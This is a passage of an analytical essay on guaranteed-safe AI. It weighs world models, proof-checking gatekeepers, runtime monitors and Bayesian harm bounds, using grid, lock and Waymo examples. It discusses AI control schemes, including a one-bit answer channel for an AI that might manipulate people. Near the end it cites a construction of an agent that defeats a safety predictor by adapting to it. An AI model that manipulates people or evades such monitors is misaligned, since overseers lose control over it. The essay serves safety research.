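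Ammann accepts that the guarantees apply to a model and that no model represents the world perfectly, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. This is the idea of a sound over-approximation, and it answers Dickson's version of the objection well. The grid model that put the direct line's share of the power between 60 and 72 per cent was simplified and uncertain, but it still supported a true conclusion whenever the real share was in that range.

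Dickson has a stronger argument about how much a model would have to include. Both sides discuss the threat of a machine that synthesises DNA for a dangerous virus. Dickson thinks the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects is to simulate it in a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

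An over-approximation could avoid most of this work. Ammann proposes checking every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If no pair can, the virus cannot infect a person, and nobody needs to simulate the rest of the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says it is still too hard for current technology.

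The proposal replaces an impossible simulation with a long but finite list of pairs, so Dickson is wrong that only a complete simulation would do. But the test is sound only if the calculation never misses a pair that binds and the list includes every way into a cell. Dickson mentions that someone could also do harm by inserting DNA into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A sequence used that way need not encode any protein that opens a cell, so the test would pass it even if it were right about every pair on its list, just as a study that left out the 92 kV network in the Southwest could be right about every line it contained.

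Hatfield-Dodds is more sceptical of this line of reply than Dickson is. In response to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. "Non-vacuous" matters here because it excludes models too broad to certify anything.

This goes too far as a claim about all physical systems. Tabas and Zhang certified useful control actions on a simulated grid for every disturbance in a bounded set, and engineers can check whether a real grid's disturbances fit such a set. For open environments, though, Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument so far, because supporters have not produced a counterexample. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its engineers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. But Ammann notes that this abstraction has no certified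 error bound, so the robot shows only that a rough model can be useful, which the critics do not deny.

### Knowing the state of the world

A model also needs data about the situation the AI acts in. Dickson considers getting this data one of the hardest parts of modelling, and complains that the 2024 paper leaves it to a footnote. His example is a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

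Ammann replies that complete data are necessary only for a deterministic model, which predicts a single future from a single starting point. Modelers can instead assign probabilities to an unknown quantity, assign ranges of probabilities to it (imprecise probability), or leave it entirely open.

The choice makes a practical difference in the triangle. Suppose nobody knows whether the line between buses 2 and 3 is open. If it is, a transfer of 150 MW would overload the direct line. The operator accepts a risk of at most 0.5 per cent.

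| What the model assumes about the line | Risk of overload at 150 MW | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open with probability 0.1% | 0.1% | Allow |
| Open with probability between 0 and 1% | Up to 1% | Refuse |
| Open or closed, with no probability given | Up to 100% | Refuse |

So the reply is correct, but the less the model assumes, the less it permits.

A further limit is that a model can leave a quantity's value open only if it includes that quantity. An engineer modeling a South Australian wind turbine could have allowed for any starting value of the dip counter, but only if the model included the counter.

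Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both the 2023 and the 2024 papers, answers a related worry, that science lacks a complete set of rules for the physical world. He argues that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Even if he is right, the grid accidents suggest that incomplete physics is seldom the problem, since none of them needed new physics to explain it. The missing information was the status of a few lines in Ohio and a setting in the turbines' software in South Australia. A Level 4 model comes with a proof that its equations follow from physical law, but physical law does not determine which switches are open at a given time.

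### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds sums up much of his case in a remark about the three components: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Instead of showing that their AI is safe, developers now have to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it might or might not happen.

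Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Part of their answer is that the model should include its own uncertainty. They give a simple formula for a specification that covers n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the policy provably meets the specification in the model, then the real system meets it with probability at least

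(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This restates the earlier bound for errors in probabilities as a bound on the probability of success. If ε is one in a million, it guarantees only a 90 per cent probability of a safe year for a grid controller that acts every five minutes. Engineers would need about 29 years of independent steps without an error to support even that value of ε with 95 per cent confidence, and the value would also have to hold for the actions that an optimiser chooses.

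The paper also argues that the AI systems people fear most are ones that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, so are accurate models of the world. But a safety proof needs a more complete model than a plan does. Someone who wanted to overload the triangle would need to know only that one line was open, while a safety proof has to cover all three lines, their ratings and their relays. An AI might also hold its knowledge in a form that nobody can read, and the paper accepts that there may sometimes be a trade-off between a model that humans can interpret and one that predicts well.

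The last argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and a world model merely makes them explicit. Ammann adds that it is not clear that guaranteed-safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than the alternatives.

Testing needs assumptions too, above all that future conditions will resemble the tests, but some methods can need much stronger assumptions than others. In the triangle, the rule "never transfer more than 110 MW" relies on some assumptions, but far fewer than a certificate for 165 MW. The rule is safe for any reactances and with any single line out, while the certificate holds only if all three lines are in service and their reactances are in the recorded ratio.

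Making assumptions explicit is still valuable, so saying that the proposal only moves the problem understates what it would achieve. An auditor can open a grid model and see that a neighbour's 92 kV lines are missing, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. But the auditor has to know that the lines exist, because an explicit model makes a wrong entry easy to check without revealing what its builders never thought of.

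### How strong a guarantee, and for how long?

Dickson says that supporters hope for proofs that effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero, and that he would find rough estimates much more reasonable. Ammann calls this a false choice, because there are options between certainty and a rough estimate. One is a proven bound, for example that the chance of a component exceeding 15 degrees is at most 1 per cent. Another is a calculation that provably approaches the right bound given enough computing time, although it can mislead if stopped early, because it may not yet have found a rare way the system can fail.

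In the discussion of his critique, Dickson replied that only guarantees close to 100 per cent would be interesting for the worst threats. He has a point when an adversary can keep trying. If a DNA machine lets through each dangerous request with an independent probability of 1 per cent, someone who makes 100 such requests has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A grid operator faces this problem less often, and might value a proof that a controller causes at most one blackout in a century.

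Both sides agree that guarantees are easier over short periods. Dickson treats this as a limitation, while Ammann treats it as something designers can use. An AI could be allowed to act for a fixed time, then shut down unless the verifier approved it again. Or the verifier could check only that a trusted backup controller could still recover the system, which can mean looking as little as two steps ahead.

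Short horizons stop prediction errors from growing, but they don't correct a wrong starting point. In one five-minute step, a filter overloaded a line because its model wrongly showed a parallel path. The recovery check also relies on a model to determine which states the backup can recover from.

For errors that remain, Ammann proposes a runtime monitor that hands control to the backup when observations contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless if anyone believed there was a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but not a reason to reject the design, which adds a monitor to the proof because the proof might not apply. Aircraft builders similarly calculate the strength of a wing and also inspect it. On grids, the difficulty with monitors was detecting the error from the available measurements, and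 doing so in time.

### Designing the world to fit the proof

When critics ask how anyone could verify a system as messy as the real world, Omohundro's main reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. No program can decide whether an arbitrary piece of software is safe, but programmers can avoid this problem by writing their software together with a proof of its safety. He wants to extend this practice to hardware and to put a gatekeeper between powerful AI and anything dangerous. The AI would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper would only have to check it.

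The DNA machine shows how much this changes the problem. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machines to verify that a sequence is safe for humans, which he believed would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler, a machine that provably makes only the sequences on a list drawn up by a biosafety board.

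A machine like that is plausible, and the proof would require no biology, but the board would need a lot of it to decide which sequences belong on the list. Every new sequence would have to wait for the board's approval, including those that researchers need for vaccines. The proof would assure the public that the machine makes only approved sequences, but not that those sequences are safe.

The same division appears wherever a designed system interacts with one that nobody designed to be verified. Programmers can prove that their software keeps working whatever anyone sends to it, but to prove that it never harms anything else, they would need a model of everything it might reach, including undiscovered faults in other people's software. IID faced the same problem on a power grid in 2011, when the failure came from outside the network it knew well.

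*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that could show whether the approach works for physical objects. One is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the comments under the article, Omohundro sketches how the lock's design could help with the proof. In today's locks, the part that senses a key's shape also checks whether it is correct, and lock-pickers exploit this. If the two parts were separate, a picker could learn nothing about the correct key from the part within reach.

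Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a compact test of the whole approach and offered to bet against it. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 of his own money against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking and at least three working copies of the lock exist. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys and be public before anyone tries to pick the lock. If such locks exist by then, Goldhaber wins if credible expert attempts to pick them have failed by the end of 2027, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one has succeeded. If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if no one makes a credible attempt to pick them, each man gives half his stake to charity.

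Goldhaber has not conceded, but he later put his chance of winning below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software with physical hardware to start within six months, and none had. The bet is therefore a better measure of how much work people are doing than of what is possible, since a lack of attempts to build the lock does not show that a proof would fail.

Even a security proof for a lock depends on a world model. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Omohundro replied that any security proof is relative to a stated class of attackers. A lock could therefore have a correct proof and still be opened by a tool outside that class.

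### Bounding harm across many models

Another way to deal with an uncertain world model is to use many models at once. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, developed this idea with other researchers in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Bayesian methods give each candidate model a prior probability and update it as data arrive. A cautious system blocks an action if any still-credible model predicts too much harm, rather than relying on the most probable model or the average.

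A simple version of the argument shows why this can work. Let P(τ) be the prior probability of model τ and P(τ | D) its probability after data D. The system keeps τ as long as

P(τ | D) ≥ δ P(τ),

where δ is a small number such as 0.01. Suppose τ is the true model. Dividing its prior by its updated probability gives P(D) / P(D | τ), which compares how well all the candidates together predicted the data with how well the true model did. This ratio starts at 1, and on average it does not grow when τ is true. A standard result, Ville's inequality, then says that the chance of it ever exceeding 1/δ is at most δ. So with δ = 0.01, the system keeps the true model for ever with a probability of at least 99 per cent. As long as it does, the highest risk that any remaining model predicts is at least as high as the true one.

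Suppose the system considers two models of the triangle. In the first, which has a prior probability of 99.9 per cent, all lines are closed. In the second, which has a prior probability of 0.1 per cent, the line between buses 2 and 3 is open. A transfer of 150 MW is safe in the first model and certain to cause an overload in the second. The average risk is 0.1 per cent, but the cautious system treats it as 100 per cent and blocks the transfer. Suppose also that the present transfer is 90 MW and a meter on the direct line, accurate to 5 MW, reads 60 MW. If the line between buses 2 and 3 were open, the meter should read 90 MW. The probability that the line is open therefore falls to about one in 70 billion, so the system drops the second model and can allow 150 MW. If the only meters were at the buses, both models would predict the same readings and the system would continue to block the transfer.

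This improves on a fixed worst case, because measurements can recover capacity given up as a precaution. But the theorem assumes that the true model is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. In practice, at least one candidate has to be close enough to the truth to predict both the data and the harm. If none is, the highest risk any of them predicts may be far too low. If every candidate model of a South Australian wind turbine had omitted its dip counter, each dip the turbine rode through would only have strengthened the prediction that it would survive the next one.

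The calculation is also far too large to do exactly for a realistic set of models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximating it with neural networks or random sampling, both of which should improve with more computation. But such approximations can easily miss improbable models. In the triangle example, a thousand random draws from the prior would miss the open-line model 37 per cent of the time, and the cautious rule depends on finding improbable but dangerous models like this one.

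### Cheaper proofs and the same assumptions

Some doubts about guaranteed-safe AI concerned the effort of writing the proofs, which used to take experts years. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. That forecast has held up well. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI's success rate at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, a language made for verification, and 27 per cent in Lean. AI can now write much longer proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", certified a 17-million-line Lean proof of that conjecture about prime numbers, which a mathematician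 at Anthropic had found with the company's AI, Claude.

This greatly weakens the objection from cost but not the objection from model error. Dickson had foreseen this, since he expected AI to help with proofs and thought the modelling was the hard part. A computer can check every step of a certificate for the triangle, however long, but the certificate will still cover only the case in which all three lines are closed.

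When proofs are easy to produce, people mainly need to check the specification and the assumptions. Tegmark says the proof-checking program has only about 300 lines, so a few people can examine it thoroughly and everyone else can rely on it. A powerful prover may also exploit mistakes in the specification or the assumptions. If a large grid model lists a line as open in one place and requires it to carry 50 MW in another, the assumptions contradict each other, and any specification can be proved from them. The proof would pass the checker without showing that the real grid meets the specification.

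AI may also help with modelling. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, point out contradictions and produce surprising consequences for a human expert to judge. Such tools could well have caught the contradiction in that grid model. But to find an unrecorded relay setting, they would need access to the relay or its documents, which greater mathematical skill would not give them.

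### Where the proposal is meant to apply

Ammann considers guaranteed-safe AI best suited to fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Problems that depend on what particular individuals do are also a poor fit, unless their actions average out, as the demand of many electricity customers does.

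These limits answer much of what Dickson says about misinformation and human minds, but Hatfield-Dodds objects to how supporters use them. He says supporters point to closed, well-understood fields to show that the approach is feasible, but explain why it matters by saying that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He grants that different people often make the two arguments.

Ammann's post gives two reasons why narrow uses could still matter for general AI. Many separate applications could add up to wide coverage, and secure infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile AI or its user could do. The post also describes a way to use an AI that might be able to manipulate people. The method does not need a model of human psychology. The AI would receive only formal problems, and would have to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer exists. It could then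 either give that answer or refuse, so it could pass on at most one bit of its own choosing. This might work for finding the cheapest generation schedule within a grid's limits, if only one schedule is cheapest, but not for advice or other tasks with many good answers.

Dalrymple worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) when the 2024 paper appeared. The agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. Part of the money went to a modelling language that can express the kinds of uncertainty Ammann describes. Two of the programme's projects, SAGEflex and SAINTES, were about power grids. ARIA later dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned towards cybersecurity.

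ARIA did not cite a failure of grid modelling as a reason for the change, so the change is not evidence that sound grid models are impossible. But the programme best placed to provide new evidence on the question will now provide less of it.

Premise 2 is easier to satisfy for software, because the model of a program can be the program's own code. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support verifying software. But the code runs on physical hardware. In the discussion under his article with Goldhaber, Omohundro describes the Rowhammer attack, in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. A proof about the software normally assumes that stored data stay the same until the program changes them, and an attacker can make that assumption false on most such chips.

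## Which grid safeguards carry over to open-ended environments

Ammann counts electrical grids among the fields best suited to guaranteed-safe AI, and grids have properties that make a guarantee easier to support. The table compares seven of these properties with conditions in open-ended environments such as a household, a market or the internet.

| Condition | On a grid | In an open-ended environment | What a guarantee loses without it |
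|---|---|---|---|
| A known list of relevant variables | Lines, switches, generators, relays and their settings | No complete list | The claim that something can never happen |
| Known governing equations | Circuit laws and the swing equation | Partial theories of people, markets and software | A limit on model error where there are no data |
| Measurements that reveal model error | Overlapping meters, though they miss some errors | Often only the outcome, late or not at all | The runtime monitor |
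| Actions of bounded size | Every generator and inverter has a maximum | One message or program can have very large effects | A finite margin |
| A safe state to fall back to | Usually a smaller transfer | Often none, because many actions are irreversible | The backup controller |
| Surroundings that do not adapt | Lines don't react to strategy, but traders and attackers do | People and other programs learn how the controller behaves | Probabilities estimated from past data |
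| Slow change | Years for new lines, minutes for switches | Software and habits can change within days | The certificate's validity between checks |

Grids meet most of these conditions only partly, but the gaps usually have a clear fix. For example, an operator who learns that the model is missing a relay can add it.

A complete list of variables matters because a safety certificate has to prove that accidents are impossible. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot planner that starts with an incomplete model and extends it as it works. This is a sensible way to finish a task, since one workable plan is enough. But the paper acknowledges that proving a task impossible in an open world is generally intractable, and a safety proof has to establish the same kind of fact about accidents.

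Governing equations limit how wrong a model can be in situations that nobody has measured. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, prove that data alone cannot do this. Suppose a plan passes through a state where there are no measurements. Take any system that fits the data and make two versions that differ from it only near that state, one where the next state is higher by an amount *a* and one where it is lower by *a*. Both versions fit every measurement, so a certifier's predicted range must cover both, extending at least *a* in each direction. The data don't limit *a*, so no finite range is safe.

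A sound certifier with a finite error range therefore has to assume something about the model's error away from the data. On a grid, that assumption can come from physics. In the triangle, for example, the direct line's share of a transfer cannot exceed 1.

Where physics doesn't help, Huang, Zhang and colleagues ask the engineer to supply a limit on how fast the error can change. Suppose the model's error on the direct line was 1 MW at a transfer of 120 MW, and the engineer assumes that it changes by at most 0.1 MW for each extra megawatt. The error at 150 MW is then at most 4 MW, so the predicted 100 MW is safe. An exact reading of a 3 MW error at 130 MW would refute the assumption, but no number of readings up to 130 MW could confirm that it holds up to 150 MW.

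These safeguards also depend on the environment's rules staying the same. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) presents a robot planner that checks its plans against formal rules. The planner can learn new facts but not new rules, which the paper calls a major hurdle in environments where new objects and preferences keep appearing. This would hardly matter on a grid, because a new line obeys the same circuit laws as an old one.

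Tabas and Zhang could compute a region that their simulated grid never leaves because disturbances and corrections both had a known maximum. An AI agent that writes and runs programs has no comparable limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers an agent that runs a harmless program p and, if p ever finishes, runs a dangerous program q. The agent is unsafe exactly when p finishes. A method that predicted the safety of every such agent could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. With limits on memory and running time, an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the computation can become hopelessly long.

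The paper's title claims too much. The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every agent, but it doesn't stop engineers from proving that a particular agent is safe. A grid controller that can only output a transfer between 0 and 163 MW cannot run q. The theorem doesn't rule out Omohundro's gatekeeper either, although the gatekeeper will block some safe programs.

Franco and Gershenson also show how an agent can defeat a safety prediction by adapting to it. For any program that predicts whether agents are safe, they construct an agent that runs the predictor on itself, then does something harmless if the prediction is "unsafe" and runs a dangerous program if it is "safe". A transmission line does not adapt to a filter's predictions, but a fraudster who can query a filter repeatedly may learn to evade it by trial and error.

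### Do failures on grids predict worse failures elsewhere?

Whether the accidents show that guaranteed-safe AI is hopeless depends on why the grid models failed. Someone could argue that if models fail on grids, where engineers know the physics and document the equipment, they will fail worse everywhere else.

In most of the accidents, somebody already had the information the model lacked. MISO had received the signal that the Harding–Chamberlin breakers were open. RWE knew its own relay setting, and IID knew its 92 kV network. A working group had reported nearly all the omissions in the western model years before the 1996 collapse. The manufacturers of the South Australian turbines presumably knew about the limit on voltage dips, since it was a preset value in the control software. These were failures of upkeep and communication, and they don't show that an adequate model was impossible.

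Other cases look more like failures of modelling. After the 1996 collapse, two teams of experts had the recordings but still disagreed about how the loads had behaved. According to ESIG, no plant model could recreate the 2022 disturbance near Odessa. These failures arose where customers' appliances or manufacturers' software determined what the grid did, the parts of a grid that most resemble an open-ended environment.

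The accidents are also a biased sample, because investigators don't study uneventful days. A control room that checked its grid every five minutes from 1996 to 2025 made about three million checks, nearly all with a model that was wrong in some respect. Decades of mostly secure operation are strong evidence that an imperfect model can be good enough.

The grid's safety record is the result of models, N-1 margins, relays and experienced staff working together. Most checks of the models took place well away from operating limits, where an error of a few per cent does no harm. A learned controller that used the spare capacity to save money would spend more of its time near those limits, where the models have been checked least. Ghosh (2026) argues in *Reduced-Order Models* that operators of critical facilities keep to conservative rules of thumb, even though the rules are not especially good,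 because their errors are bounded.

The argument from grids to harder environments is therefore weak as it stands. Grid models have usually been good enough, and when they were not, the remedy was often to ask someone who knew the answer. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that open-ended environments often have nobody to ask. For example, no owner keeps records of how a stranger will react to a chatbot's advice. There may also be no equivalent of the N-1 rule to provide a margin for error.

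### Road driving

Driving falls between a grid and an open-ended environment. Engineers know how a car moves, and physics limits how hard it can brake or turn. The car can usually stop, although stopping on a freeway is itself dangerous. But other road users adapt to what the car does, and a construction crew can change the layout of a road overnight. A closed lane resembles an open switch on a grid, because both break a connection without removing the equipment.

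Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes a series of incidents on California's freeways alongside these figures. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

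The 82 per cent figure is statistical evidence rather than a certificate. Its advantage over a proof is that it comes from counting crashes, so it requires no world model and includes crashes with causes that nobody had thought to model. But an average can hide a rare condition in which the cars do badly. Suppose construction closures account for one mile in 10,000, human drivers crash there as often per mile as elsewhere, and driverless cars crash there ten times as often as humans. The overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81.9 per cent. Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have changed the figure.

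A certificate would not necessarily have done better, since it would have covered closures only if its model included them. Finding a gap in the model may also not be enough to fix it. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures, but according to the state, Waymo's cars continued to enter active construction zones. MISO's analyst could fix a wrong line status in 2003 by correcting one entry in the model, but construction closures have no single entry to correct because crews mark them with many combinations of cones, signs, vehicles and people.

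Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. A software change can also invalidate a certificate, but a computer can repeat the proof as soon as the new version exists, while new crash statistics require millions more miles of driving.

California restricted the cars to conditions with better evidence, much as a grid operator would with a doubtful line. It could do this because the cars can drive on city streets without using the freeway. Reimer also points out that remote staff step in when the cars have problems, so their safety record, like that of the grids, partly reflects human help.

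### World models learned from data

Nobody can write equations for everything that happens on a street or in a kitchen, so many developers train a neural network on recordings to predict what will happen next. A grid engineer who doubts a reactance can put a range on it and repeat the proof, but a neural network's weights generally don't correspond to anything an engineer could look up or measure, so it has no comparable parameters to put ranges on.

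*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, notes that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its training data and how well it generalises. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that learned models often leave out causal dependencies, uncertainty bounds and operating limits. A model may correctly predict that collisions are more common in poor visibility, yet be unable to show how safety would change if a particular sensor deteriorated.

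When a model has no named parameters, developers look for a measure of its overall error. One common method is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on four simulated control tasks with a widely used type of learned model. Over long predictions, the model tended to drift back towards situations that were common in its training data. The networks then agreed with one another even as their predictions moved further from what the simulator did. When the familiar situations were rewarding, the model could also overestimate the reward, and an optimiser would favour those predictions.

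Comparing predictions with observations works better than measuring disagreement between networks. In one simulation from *When World Models Lie*, a car enters a slippery zone that makes it travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A filter that tracked the prediction error became more cautious as soon as the car entered the zone, and steered it away from the obstacle. In tests with a real robot arm that received outdated camera images, the strongest competing filter prevented half as many failures as this one.

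The method still gives no formal guarantee of safety. Its theorem limits how often the prediction error may exceed the allowance that the filter makes for it. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, the limit over T steps is

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T,

and it holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent. For 100 steps this comes to 47 per cent, so the error could exceed the allowance almost half the time without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes.

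Even a perfect prediction record may not be enough. Learned models usually compress camera images into a shorter description, and Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show what can happen when the compression discards something relevant to safety. A simple version of their example has two quantities:

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = x₂.

The system is safe as long as 1 − x₁ − x₂ is not negative, but the compressed description contains only x₁. Suppose x₁ and the control input u are both zero. The system stays safe forever if x₂ starts at exactly zero, but if x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows exponentially and the system becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds. The model predicts x₁ perfectly in both cases, and no monitor that receives only x₁ and u can distinguish them.

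This is the same problem as in the triangle with meters only at the buses, but it is worse for a learned model because nobody chose what to leave out. An engineer can see from a diagram that a line has no meter, but has no list of what a compressed description omits.

Mootz and colleagues also show that a certificate can still hold after compression if the hidden quantity stays within a limited range and two margins are added. One covers the model's prediction error, and the other covers the largest loss of safety among states that share the same description. If x₂ never exceeded 0.2 in the example, the second margin would be 0.2. In experiments with a simulated pole balanced on a cart, the second margin indicated which descriptions would support a useful safety bound, while the prediction error did not. Developers who report only prediction error therefore omit the more informative number.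 To calculate it, however, they need a definition of safety in terms of the physical state, which may be unavailable in the environments where learned models are most attractive.

Some researchers want learned models that people can inspect. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model writes the world model as program code, which must pass test runs and satisfy declared rules before the system accepts it. The paper argues that because the code runs exactly, model error does not distort the scores of policies tested in it. That is true of the world the code describes, but the code can still misdescribe the real world.

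Ghosh points to older models that engineers built from data, with error bounds. In one research data centre, a model reduced the readings of about 100 temperature sensors to a few recurring patterns, and a controller used it to adjust the cooling. An analytical bound showed in advance when the predictions were reliable enough to act on. Ghosh argues that the lack of such bounds, more than inaccuracy, keeps learned world models out of power and process control. But the older bounds relied on constants calibrated at one site and covered only seconds of operation. These bounds show that a model learned from data can support a guarantee in a setting that already meets most of the conditions in the table.

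### Do narrow guarantees add up?

If open-ended environments are too hard to model as a whole, many narrow guarantees might still cover much of what matters, as Ammann suggests. That would require separately verified systems to remain safe when they operate together.

Suppose two learned controllers share the triangle. Controller A sends up to 150 MW from bus 1 to bus 3, and its certificate shows at most 100 MW on the direct line between them. Controller B sends up to 60 MW from a new generator at bus 2 to bus 3. A third of this flows through bus 1, so B's certificate shows at most 20 MW on that line. Together they can put 120 MW on the line, which has a limit of 110 MW. Both proofs are valid, but each assumes that the other controller is idle.

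*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal formal example in which two agents together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone. For example, one agent might be able to read confidential files but not send messages, while the other can send messages but not read the files. Spera also found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks in two public collections included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such combinations are therefore common, but the figure does not measure how many tasks were unsafe.

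A component can be designed to meet a condition on how it affects its neighbours, so Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot repair the problem is too strong. If A is limited to putting 90 MW on the direct line and B to 20 MW, the total stays within 110 MW however each operates within its limit. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the proof for each component assumes that the other keeps to its limit and guarantees that the component keeps to its own. The drawback is that A can send only 135 MW in total, even when B is idle.

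Stability needs a different kind of guarantee, because inverters that are stable on their own can be unstable together. On the earlier feeder, a single inverter with a gain of 15 was stable when X was 0.10. If two such inverters at the same point both respond to the same voltage error, the effective gain is 30 and each error is 1 − 3 = −2 times the last, so it doubles in size at every step. *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (Huang, Häberle and colleagues, 2026) describes real oscillations that arise when converters, a class of equipment that includes inverters, interact with the grid. A model of the whole grid is often unavailable because manufacturers and operators don't share their data.

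Passivity offers a way round this. Let Vᵢ be the energy stored in device i and pᵢ the power flowing into it, both measured relative to normal operation. The device is passive if

dVᵢ/dt ≤ pᵢ,

which means that it never releases more energy than it has taken in or stored. If the network is passive too, its stored energy V₀ satisfies dV₀/dt ≤ −Σᵢ pᵢ, because whatever flows into the devices flows out of the network. Adding these inequalities makes the power terms cancel:

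d/dt (V₀ + Σᵢ Vᵢ) ≤ 0.

If every connected device is passive, the total stored energy cannot grow, so neither can an oscillation. Each manufacturer can check its own device without knowing what else is connected. Some grid codes already use this idea. Fingrid, the Finnish transmission operator, requires certain converters to present a positive resistance to the grid at most frequencies up to 250 Hz. However, *Systematic SDP Search for Decentralized Stability Certificates* (2026) notes that strict passivity rejects many designs that are stable in practice.

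In a power grid, narrow guarantees combine into a broader one because the devices affect one another through a physical connection where energy balances. The agents that leak the confidential files interact through information, and copying a file uses up nothing that a contract could limit. Their owners can still forbid particular combinations, but only ones they have thought of.

Probabilistic guarantees also weaken as more of them are combined. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the standard bound that if each of n parts fails with probability at most p, the whole fails with probability at most np, even if the failures aren't independent. If p is 0.1 per cent, the bound is 10 per cent for 100 parts and 100 per cent for 1,000 parts, at which point it guarantees nothing. Each part's probability also applies only while its assumptions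 hold, so some other part, or a person, has to ensure that they do.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes machine-checked limits on what AI agents may do, gives the example of an agent that provably records every payment within its budget. That proof doesn't show that the service it paid charged no additional fees. The paper therefore asks the parties to decide who is responsible for each remaining assumption. In the Southwest in 2011, the companies' studies depended on conditions in one another's networks, and no company had made sure that all those conditions were right.

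Contracts could at least make safety guarantees easier to maintain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that when developers replace one component, they should have to re-establish only the contracts and evidence that depend on it. In the triangle, B's certificate would remain valid if a new version of controller A still kept to 90 MW. But if a new version of the message-sending agent can also read screenshots, it may be able to reach the confidential files by a route that no contract covers.
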